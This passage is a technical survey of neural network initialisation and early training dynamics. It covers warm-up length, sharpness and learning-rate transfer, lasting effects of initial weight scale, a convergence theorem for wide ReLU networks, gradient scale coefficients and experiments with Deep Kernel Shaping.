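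The warm-up that gave the lowest loss was often much longer than stability required. In the best runs of 128,000 steps, it took up between 23 and 39 per cent of training. Topollai and Choromanska explain this with a quadratic loss, on which one step at learning rate η multiplies the loss along a direction of curvature h by (1 − ηh)². If ηh is 1.95 at the target rate, each step at that rate removes only about 10 per cent of the loss along this direction. During the warm-up, ηh passes through 1, where a single step removes all the loss along this direction, and an average warm-up step divides it by almost 8. But along flat directions, the warm-up makes only half as much progress as the same number of steps at the full rate. A long warm-up therefore looks worse early in training but can be better later, especially when the target rate is high.

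Warm-up helps when the first steps would be too large. It cannot restore a gradient that has vanished over 100 layers, or make two inputs distinguishable if the last layer receives the same vector for both. A network deep in the ordered phase needs a different initialisation or architecture.

### Sharpness in networks of different sizes

If sharpness limits the learning rate, a rate can transfer from a small network to a large one only if the two have similar sharpness both at the start and during training. Noci, Meterez and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Super Consistency of Neural Network Landscapes and Learning Rate Transfer*, using convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10. Under μP, the sharpness curves for different widths were almost identical, rising to about 2/η and staying there, known as the edge of stability. Under tangent-kernel scaling, sharpness rose less in wider networks,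 and the best learning rate did not transfer.

In the small linear network, the difference arises because μP divides the output by a further √N and multiplies the learning rate by N. These changes replace the factor 1/N with 1 in the equations for f and Θ. With a nonzero target, Θ then changes by an amount that does not depend on width, and width affects only the initial values.

Some properties of training still depend on network size. Even under μP, the loss and largest kernel eigenvalue of narrower networks drifted further from those of a width-4,096 network as training went on. When Noci and colleagues varied the depth, the sharpness stayed consistent across depths in networks with one layer per residual branch and branches scaled by 1/√L. It did not stay consistent with two layers per branch or in vision transformers, and the learning rate also failed to transfer in those cases. This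 link between sharpness and transfer is a correlation across a handful of architectures, so other properties of the loss could matter too.

Computing the sharpness of a large model takes a lot of computation. In *A Scalable Measure of Loss Landscape Curvature for Analyzing the Training Dynamics*, Kalra, Gagnon-Audet and colleagues (2026) use a substitute, critical sharpness, that needs only five or six forward passes. It is two divided by the critical learning rate, which is the smallest learning rate at which the optimiser's next update would raise the loss. To find this rate, they double or halve a guess until they have a lower and an upper limit, and then halve the interval four times. In checkpoints of OLMo 2 with 7 billion parameters, critical sharpness kept rising during training, as in small networks.

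Critical sharpness measures curvature only along the update, so it can miss a direction of high curvature if the gradient has only a small component along it. In a small network trained on the full dataset at every step, the true sharpness rose gradually while the critical sharpness stayed flat and then jumped.

### How soon a network loses the imprint of its initial weights

In *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?*, Das, Beneventano and colleagues (2026) varied the scale of the initial weights from 0.1 to 2.5 in a nine-layer residual network with batch normalisation, and trained it on CIFAR-10 for 300 epochs. All runs in the table used a batch size of 128. The spread is the difference between the highest and lowest mean test accuracy across the initial scales.

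| Training method | Spread in percentage points |
|---|---|
| SGD, learning rate 0.001 | 26.5 |
| SGD, learning rate 0.01 | 23.8 |
| SGD, learning rate 0.1 | 8.1 |
| SGD, learning rate 0.01, strong weight decay | 0.3 |
| Adam, learning rate 0.001 | 4.3 |

In the first row, accuracy fell from 85.0 per cent at the smallest scale to 58.6 per cent at the largest, even though every network fitted more than 99.5 per cent of its training images. Extending training to 5,000 epochs left this spread in accuracy essentially unchanged. Well-tuned SGD with momentum, weight decay and altered copies of the training images eliminated the spread and reached 94.2 per cent accuracy.

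Das and colleagues propose measuring training time for plain SGD by the sum of η² over all steps, divided by the batch size, instead of by the number of epochs. Raising the learning rate tenfold increases this measure a hundredfold, whereas going from 300 to 5,000 epochs increases it only about 17-fold. With weight decay of strength λ, the relevant quantity is λ times the sum of the learning rates. Over 300 epochs at the settings in the fourth row, it comes to more than 5, so weight decay alone would shrink the initial weights to less than 1 per cent of their size.

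Batch normalisation cancels the scale of the weights in front of it, so the initial scale mostly affects only the relative size of each step. If the weights are 25 times larger, a step changes them by a fraction 625 times smaller. Much of the initial scale's lasting effect may therefore come from a learning rate that was too low for the large weights. In residual networks with 56 and 110 layers, large initial scales increasingly prevented the network from fitting even the training images.

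Kalra and Barkeshli (2026) note that networks start with higher sharpness under the standard parameterisation than under μP, but that warm-up makes this difference negligible.

Xie, Xiong and Pu (2017), in *All You Need is Beyond a Good Init*, argued that weights initialised as orthogonal do not stay orthogonal during training, and added a penalty on ‖WᵀW − I‖² to keep them close to orthogonal. In a 44-layer convolutional network without skip connections, using this penalty instead of weight decay raised accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 3 to 4 per cent. For networks with more than 100 layers, they also had to rescale the errors during the backward pass.

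### What to log in the first hundred steps

- **Loss at every step.** A rise that reverses within about ten steps is a catapult, and SGD usually recovers from it. With Adam, even a brief spike is a reason to lengthen the warm-up. A loss that keeps growing means that the learning rate is too high.
- **Critical learning rate every few steps.** If the actual rate stays far below it, the warm-up could start higher or be shorter. If the two keep meeting, the learning rate is holding the sharpness down. In a deep, narrow network, measure it again after the first step, because the initial sharpness may already be out of date.
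- **Size of the output before the first step.** If it is large compared with the targets, expect the sharpness to fall early and warm-up to help. If it is close to zero, 2/sharpness is a better guide to when the loss will rise under squared error.
- **Length of each layer's output and gradient.** A layer or block that starts to output only zeros after a spike has probably failed for good, so restart with a lower rate or a longer warm-up. If the loss is flat and the gradients were tiny from the start, change the initialisation instead.
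- **Relative change in the tangent kernel on about ten inputs.** While it stays near zero, the initial kernel still predicts how fast the errors shrink. Once the change is comparable to the kernel itself, those predictions no longer apply.
- **Length of the weights relative to their initial length.** If it hardly changes over a much longer run, the initial scale may still affect the result, even when the training accuracy is perfect.

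## Judging what a preserved signal proves about training

*A Convergence Theory for Deep Learning via Over-Parameterization* (Allen-Zhu, Li and Song, 2018) proves that gradient descent from He initialisation, which preserves the signal, drives the training loss of a ReLU network towards zero at any depth if the layers are wide enough. The proof needs widths far beyond those used in practice, so we have to rely on experiments for real networks. Experiments have found networks that train despite failing a signal-preservation check, as well as networks that pass but do not train.

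### A convergence theorem for wide ReLU networks

Take a network with L hidden layers of N neurons, weight variance σ_w² = 2 and a single output. The m training inputs have length 1 and are at least a distance τ apart. The loss is the squared error summed over the inputs. Allen-Zhu and colleagues train only the hidden layers and leave the first and last layers at their random initial values, so the network cannot succeed just by fitting its last layer to random features.

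The proof starts from three properties of the untrained network:

- every layer's response to every training input has a length of about 1;
- no run of consecutive layers stretches any vector by more than a multiple of √L;
- inputs that start at least τ apart stay at least a fixed fraction of τ apart in every layer.

These properties correspond to the checks of norms, the Jacobian's largest singular value, and correlations. The second property needs a careful argument because one layer can stretch some vectors about twofold. Multiplying this over 100 layers would give a useless bound of 10³⁰ instead of a factor of 10.

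The third property holds because ReLU layers bring inputs closer together only slowly. Two inputs that start 0.01 apart are still 0.009 apart after 100 layers. In the ordered phase, where distances shrink exponentially with depth, this part of the proof would fail.

The next step shows that small weight changes preserve these properties. Suppose training adds to each weight matrix a change that stretches no vector by more than a factor of ω. Then at most about NLω^(2/3) neurons per layer switch between active and inactive, and each layer's output moves by at most about ωL^(5/2). Weight changes during training depend on the initial weights, so Allen-Zhu and colleagues cannot assume the two are independent. They instead prove these bounds for every change of this size.

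It follows that the gradient is large whenever the loss is. One input contributes the matrix δhᵀ to a layer's gradient, where δ is the error signal, and the earlier steps ensure that both vectors are long enough. The contributions of different inputs could still cancel, for example if two inputs had the same h and opposite errors. The distance between inputs prevents this, and the result is

squared gradient ≥ constant × loss × τN/m².

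Near the initial weights, there is therefore no flat point at which training could get stuck with a positive loss.

The last step is to show that following the gradient lowers the loss. The standard argument requires a smooth loss, but ReLU has a kink at zero. Allen-Zhu and colleagues bound the error the kink causes and show that it becomes unimportant as the width grows. Each step then reduces the loss by at least a fixed fraction, and the loss falls fast enough that the weights stay in the region where the bounds hold.

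The theorem requires a width that is polynomial in m, L and 1/τ. The learning rate is τ/(PN), where P is another polynomial in m and L. Allen-Zhu and colleagues did not try to keep these polynomials small, and they acknowledge that the theorem might not apply directly to practical networks. In the proof, training moves each weight matrix by a distance ω of about C/√N, where C depends on m and τ. Even if C were 1, keeping ωL^(5/2) below 1 would require more than L⁵ neurons per layer, which is 100,000 for 10 layers and 10 billion for 100.

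The learning rate is just as far from what is used in practice. Its factor of 1/N is normal for this way of scaling the weights, but P and τ make the rate tiny. Even with P = 1, the bound for 1,000 inputs at least 0.1 apart guarantees only that each step removes about a hundred-millionth of the loss. Most of this looseness comes from treating ReLU's kink as a worst case, and smooth activations would allow much better bounds.

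The theorem also holds however the labels relate to the inputs, even if the labels are random, so it does not by itself guarantee anything about performance on new data.

The theorem's conclusion probably holds well outside the region its proof covers. In practice, weights often move further than the theorem allows. Allen-Zhu and colleagues plotted the loss around the current weights of a 19-layer VGG network at six points during training on CIFAR-10. In their plots, the gradient was still large enough, and following it still lowered the loss.

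### Failed checks that rescaling can repair

The least serious fault is a uniform error in the norms. Kaiming He's 30-layer ReLU network stalled with Xavier initialisation. If its layers have equal widths and no biases, each weight is 1/√2 times what He initialisation would give, so multiplying the output by 2¹⁵ = 32,768 makes it compute the same function as the He-initialised network. With half that network's learning rate, it also trains identically, apart from rounding errors.

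Philipp, Song and Carbonell (2017), in *The exploding gradient problem demystified*, prove that for any trainable network, one can construct an equally trainable one whose Jacobians grow exponentially with depth, provided the training algorithm rescales each layer's gradient to match. Adam does part of this rescaling automatically. A network with exponentially growing Jacobians is therefore not necessarily hard to train.

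They propose measuring the gradient scale coefficient instead. This is the typical relative change in the output when an earlier layer's response undergoes a small random change of a given relative size. It equals the Jacobian's typical stretching factor times the length of the earlier layer's response, divided by the length of the output. In a ReLU network without biases, multiplying the weights by constants changes these quantities in ways that cancel, so the coefficient is the same for every weight variance.

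Rescaling the weights cannot remove a large coefficient. With a coefficient of 5,700, changing an early layer's weights by about 0.02 per cent can change the output by 100 per cent. Larger steps are useless because the gradient describes the loss accurately only close to the current weights. Philipp and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, if the coefficient grows exponentially with depth, so does the number of steps needed for many layers to learn jointly.

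Rescaling also cannot separate two inputs once they produce the same vector at some layer, because multiplying both vectors by the same factor leaves them equal. If a small difference remains, subtracting the part the vectors share and enlarging the rest can amplify it. Batch normalisation does this, but it also makes gradients grow.

Philipp and colleagues trained networks with 51 layers, mostly 100 neurons wide, on CIFAR-10. They used either one learning rate for the whole network or a separate rate for each layer. To find a layer's rate, they trained that layer alone for an epoch at several rates. SELU in the table is an activation function designed to keep the signal's mean and variance stable. The coefficients come from untrained networks with random inputs.

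| Layer type | Initial coefficient | Training error, one rate | Training error, separate rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 1.5 | 19.2 per cent | 31.5 per cent |
| ReLU, layer normalisation | 1.2 | 21.2 per cent | 42.5 per cent |
| tanh | 1.3 | 16.2 per cent | 23.4 per cent |
| SELU | 6.4 | 1.8 per cent | 0.2 per cent |
| tanh, layer normalisation | 72 | 17.5 per cent | 1.9 per cent |
| tanh, batch normalisation | 94 | 23.8 per cent | 12.3 per cent |
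| ReLU, batch normalisation | 5,700 | 76.7 per cent | 34.8 per cent |

The first three networks have stable gradients and lie on the edge of chaos. In the two ReLU networks the inputs become nearly indistinguishable, while the tanh network is nearly linear. Separate learning rates did not help any of them. In the other four networks, gradients grow with depth, and separate rates reduced the error in every case. With separate rates, their final errors were in the same order as their initial coefficients, so the coefficient predicted how well these four would train. But it is a poor guide on its own, since the three networks with the lowest values did worse than SELU and layer-normalised tanh.

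The batch-normalised ReLU network also needed the full training set at every step. With batches of 1,000 images, its error stayed above 89 per cent, almost chance level. Estimating a mean from 1,000 examples introduces a relative error of about 3 per cent, and a coefficient in the thousands amplifies that error until it dominates the output.

Two chaotic networks fitted the training data better than any network on the edge of chaos. This counts against the idea that χ₁ = 1 is always best, but not against the depth-scale rule of Schoenholz and colleagues. Layer normalisation gives the tanh network's pre-activations a variance of 1. At infinite width, the slope of the correlation map at its fixed point is therefore about 0.93, so ξ is about 14 layers. The limit under the rule is about 83 layers, so this network, with 51, was within it.

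Philipp and colleagues looked only at training error. Xiao and colleagues cite the same work as showing that tanh networks could be trained even when they were too deep to preserve any information about how similar the inputs were, but that these networks did not generalise. This agrees with Xiao and colleagues' own theory of the chaotic phase. A network that fails the correlation check may therefore fit its training data without generalising.

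### Starting with identical neurons

Blumenfeld, Gilboa and Soudry (2020), in *Beyond Signal Propagation*, asked whether the initial weights need to be random. In their ConstNet, a convolutional residual network, all neurons in a layer initially compute the same function. The first layer averages the colour channels into identical copies, and nearly all later weights are zero, so the skip connections carry the signal. The later layers keep inputs as distinct as the first layer left them, and neither signals nor gradients grow or shrink exponentially at any depth or width.

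They trained it on CIFAR-10 for 300 epochs:

| Start and training method | Test accuracy |
|---|---|
| Random weights (He initialisation) | 95.40 per cent |
| Identical neurons | 95.37 per cent |
| Identical neurons, 1 per cent dropout | 95.46 per cent |
| Identical neurons, deterministic computation | 24.79 per cent |

If two neurons have the same incoming and outgoing weights, they receive the same gradient. With deterministic computation they stay identical throughout training, and a layer of hundreds of identical neurons can do no more than a layer with one. GPUs usually add numbers in a varying order, so their rounding errors differ slightly. These differences were enough to separate the neurons and bring accuracy to the level reached with random initial weights.

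Random initial weights are therefore not necessary, but starting without them has drawbacks. Networks with identical neurons lagged a few epochs behind during training and failed at high learning rates that worked for He-initialised ones. On some hardware they stayed at 10 per cent accuracy for an unpredictable number of epochs before they began to learn.

A second network, LeakyNet, shows that the differences between neurons also have to propagate. It has no skip connections and uses a leaky ReLU with slope 0.01. Its weights are set so that every two layers together only flip the sign of the signal. Blumenfeld and colleagues connected neighbouring layers either by passing each channel's value to the corresponding channel in the next layer or by giving every channel the average of all channels in the previous layer. All channels are identical at first, so both versions pass the input's signal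 on perfectly.

| Averaging layers out of 13 | Test accuracy |
|---|---|
| 0 | 94.1 per cent |
| 3 | 93.5 per cent |
| 5 | 87.9 per cent |
| 7 | 44.9 per cent |
| 13 | 29.8 per cent |

An averaging matrix has one singular value of 1, and the rest are zero. It preserves what the channels have in common and removes the small differences that training could use to make them specialise. Checks of norms and correlations miss this loss because they measure only the directions that the inputs occupy at the start. Computing all of the Jacobian's singular values would reveal it.

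A defender of the usual checks can reply that ConstNet's failure under deterministic computation is not a practical worry, because ordinary networks start with independent random weights, which make their neurons differ from the start. Blumenfeld and colleagues largely agree. They had to impose extreme symmetry before training suffered, and adding a little noise fixed the problem.

### Networks that pass the checks but learn poorly

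Saturation can lower the accuracy of a network initialised exactly on the edge of chaos. *Criticality versus uniformity in deep neural networks* reports experiments on MNIST with tanh networks of 100 layers and 784 neurons per layer, initialised at different points along the edge. With a learning rate of around 0.001, accuracy stayed about the same up to σ_w² ≈ 2.5 and then dropped.

The paper attributes this to the distribution of tanh outputs, which are most evenly spread when the pre-activations have a variance of π²/12 ≈ 0.82. On the edge, this occurs at σ_w² = 2.00 and σ_b² = 0.104. Beyond this point, the mean squared gradient stays stable because larger weights make up for smaller slopes. But the mean squared slope on the edge is 1/σ_w², so at σ_w² = 10 it is only 0.1, and most neurons pass on very little of the gradient.

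The location of the drop also depended on the training procedure. Lower learning rates moved it to values of σ_w² up to ten times the predicted 2.00, and on greyscale CIFAR-10 images the decline was gradual. With unlimited training, the difference might disappear.

Moving along the edge towards larger biases also makes tanh networks compress the differences between inputs faster, which, rather than saturation, could account for part of the drop in accuracy. Networks with Swish, a smooth activation that does not saturate for large positive inputs, showed no clear loss of accuracy along their edge. This supports the saturation explanation, but these networks had only 40 layers and σ_w² ranged only from about 2 to 3.4.

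The paper concludes that the edge of chaos is necessary but not sufficient for the best training. It is judged necessary because 300-layer networks away from the edge did poorly everywhere. Philipp and colleagues did succeed with chaotic networks, but this is compatible with the conclusion, as their networks had only 51 layers and used separate learning rates.

A network can also pass the checks because it is too close to linear. Philipp and colleagues trained 51-layer networks with orthogonal weights and a leaky ReLU whose slope for negative inputs ranged from 0 (ordinary ReLU) to 1 (a linear network):

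| Slope for negative inputs | Training error on CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|
| 0 | 12.5 per cent |
| 0.1 | 2.7 per cent |
| 0.3 | 0.85 per cent |
| 0.5 | 0.13 per cent |
| 0.8 | 0.09 per cent |
| 0.9 | 20.5 per cent |
| 1 | 54.6 per cent |

A higher slope better preserves both the singular values and the differences between inputs. Two inputs that start at right angles have a correlation of only about 0.08 after 50 layers at a slope of 0.9, compared with about 0.3 at 0.8. Yet training was far worse at 0.9. Zhang and colleagues' rule gives a slope of 0.72 for 50 layers, which is within the range that worked best, so accepting some compression seems wise.

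The important property is how easily the network can become nonlinear, not how linear it is at first. Philipp and colleagues also tried "looks-linear" initialisation for ReLU networks, which pairs neurons with opposite signs much as Burkholz and Dubatovka do. These networks start out exactly linear, but small changes in the weights make them strongly nonlinear. Their training error fell to 0.008 per cent with a single learning rate. However, *Rapid training of deep neural networks without skip connections or normalization layers* reports difficulties in training such networks on ImageNet. It suggests that their linearity depends on a delicate symmetry, so small weight changes may alter the network's behaviour too abruptly.

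### The same initial signal with different optimisers

Deep Kernel Shaping addresses both problems by controlling how far the whole network compresses differences between inputs and how nonlinear it is. *Rapid training* tests it on ImageNet, using a 101-layer residual network with the skip connections and normalisation layers removed. Training used batches of 512 images and ran for up to 200,000 steps. An automatic search chose a separate learning-rate schedule for each method, so a badly chosen schedule is unlikely to explain the differences in their results.

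One of the optimisers was K-FAC, which estimates the curvature of the loss and takes larger steps in flat directions. Training speed compared with a standard residual network was as follows:

| Network without normalisation | SGD | K-FAC |
|---|---|---|
| No skip connections, He initialisation | Much slower | Much slower |
| No skip connections, Deep Kernel Shaping | Slower | About the same, except with ReLU |
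| Skip connections, Deep Kernel Shaping | About the same with ReLU or softplus | About the same |

Networks without skip connections needed both the better initialisation and the stronger optimiser to train fast. The initialisation made fast training possible, but SGD could not take full advantage of it. Skip connections evidently help SGD in a way that these measurements at initialisation do not capture. The gap between Deep Kernel Shaping and He initialisation was even larger in 250-layer networks on CIFAR-10.

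With K-FAC, the networks without skip connections fitted the training data as quickly as the standard residual network, but their test accuracy was still lower. The researchers considered slow training the more serious problem and expected that more regularisation would close the gap, but left this to future work. Zhang and colleagues later nearly closed the gap at 50 layers with their adjusted leaky ReLU.

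The optimiser can also determine how much the initial weights matter for generalisation. In the nine-layer residual networks of Das and colleagues, test accuracy depended far more on the initial weight scale with SGD than with Adam. AdamW and Muon behaved much like Adam, with spreads in accuracy of 4.7 and 4.0 percentage points across the scales. With batches of 16 instead of 128, the spread was 22.8 points for SGD, 10.9 for SGD with momentum and 1.6 for Adam. At a given scale, a measurement of the untrained network would be the same whichever optimiser was used, so it cannot predict the final accuracy unless we also know how the network will be trained.

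### Reading the result of a check

The right conclusion depends on the kind of network and which check it passed or failed. The table assumes a learning rate suited to the network's depth and width.

| Regime | If the network passes | If the network fails |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU network with the enormous width that the convergence theorem requires | Gradient descent will fit the training data, even with random labels | The theorem does not apply, but the network may still train |
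| Plain network much wider than it is deep | Vanishing or exploding signals should not prevent training; speed and generalisation remain open | If only the norms are wrong, rescale the weights or try Adam. If a tanh network is much deeper than 6ξ, expect ordinary training to fail |
| Plain network in the chaotic phase | A well-conditioned tangent kernel means that a very wide network can fit its training data | If depth has erased the similarities between inputs, a good fit is probably memorisation |
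| Plain network about as deep as it is wide | A pass counts only if measured on the actual network, since the infinite-width formulas can miss typical behaviour | If one random draw fails, try another. If most fail, use orthogonal weights, wider layers or skip connections |
| Nearly linear network | Signals and gradients get through, but the network may be slow to learn nonlinear functions | Look for an error in the weights, since the activation function does little harm here |
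| Residual network with normalisation | Training should start smoothly; final accuracy depends heavily on the optimiser, learning rate and regularisation | A wrong weight scale may be harmless. If gradients grow strongly with depth, shrink the branches or lengthen the warm-up |
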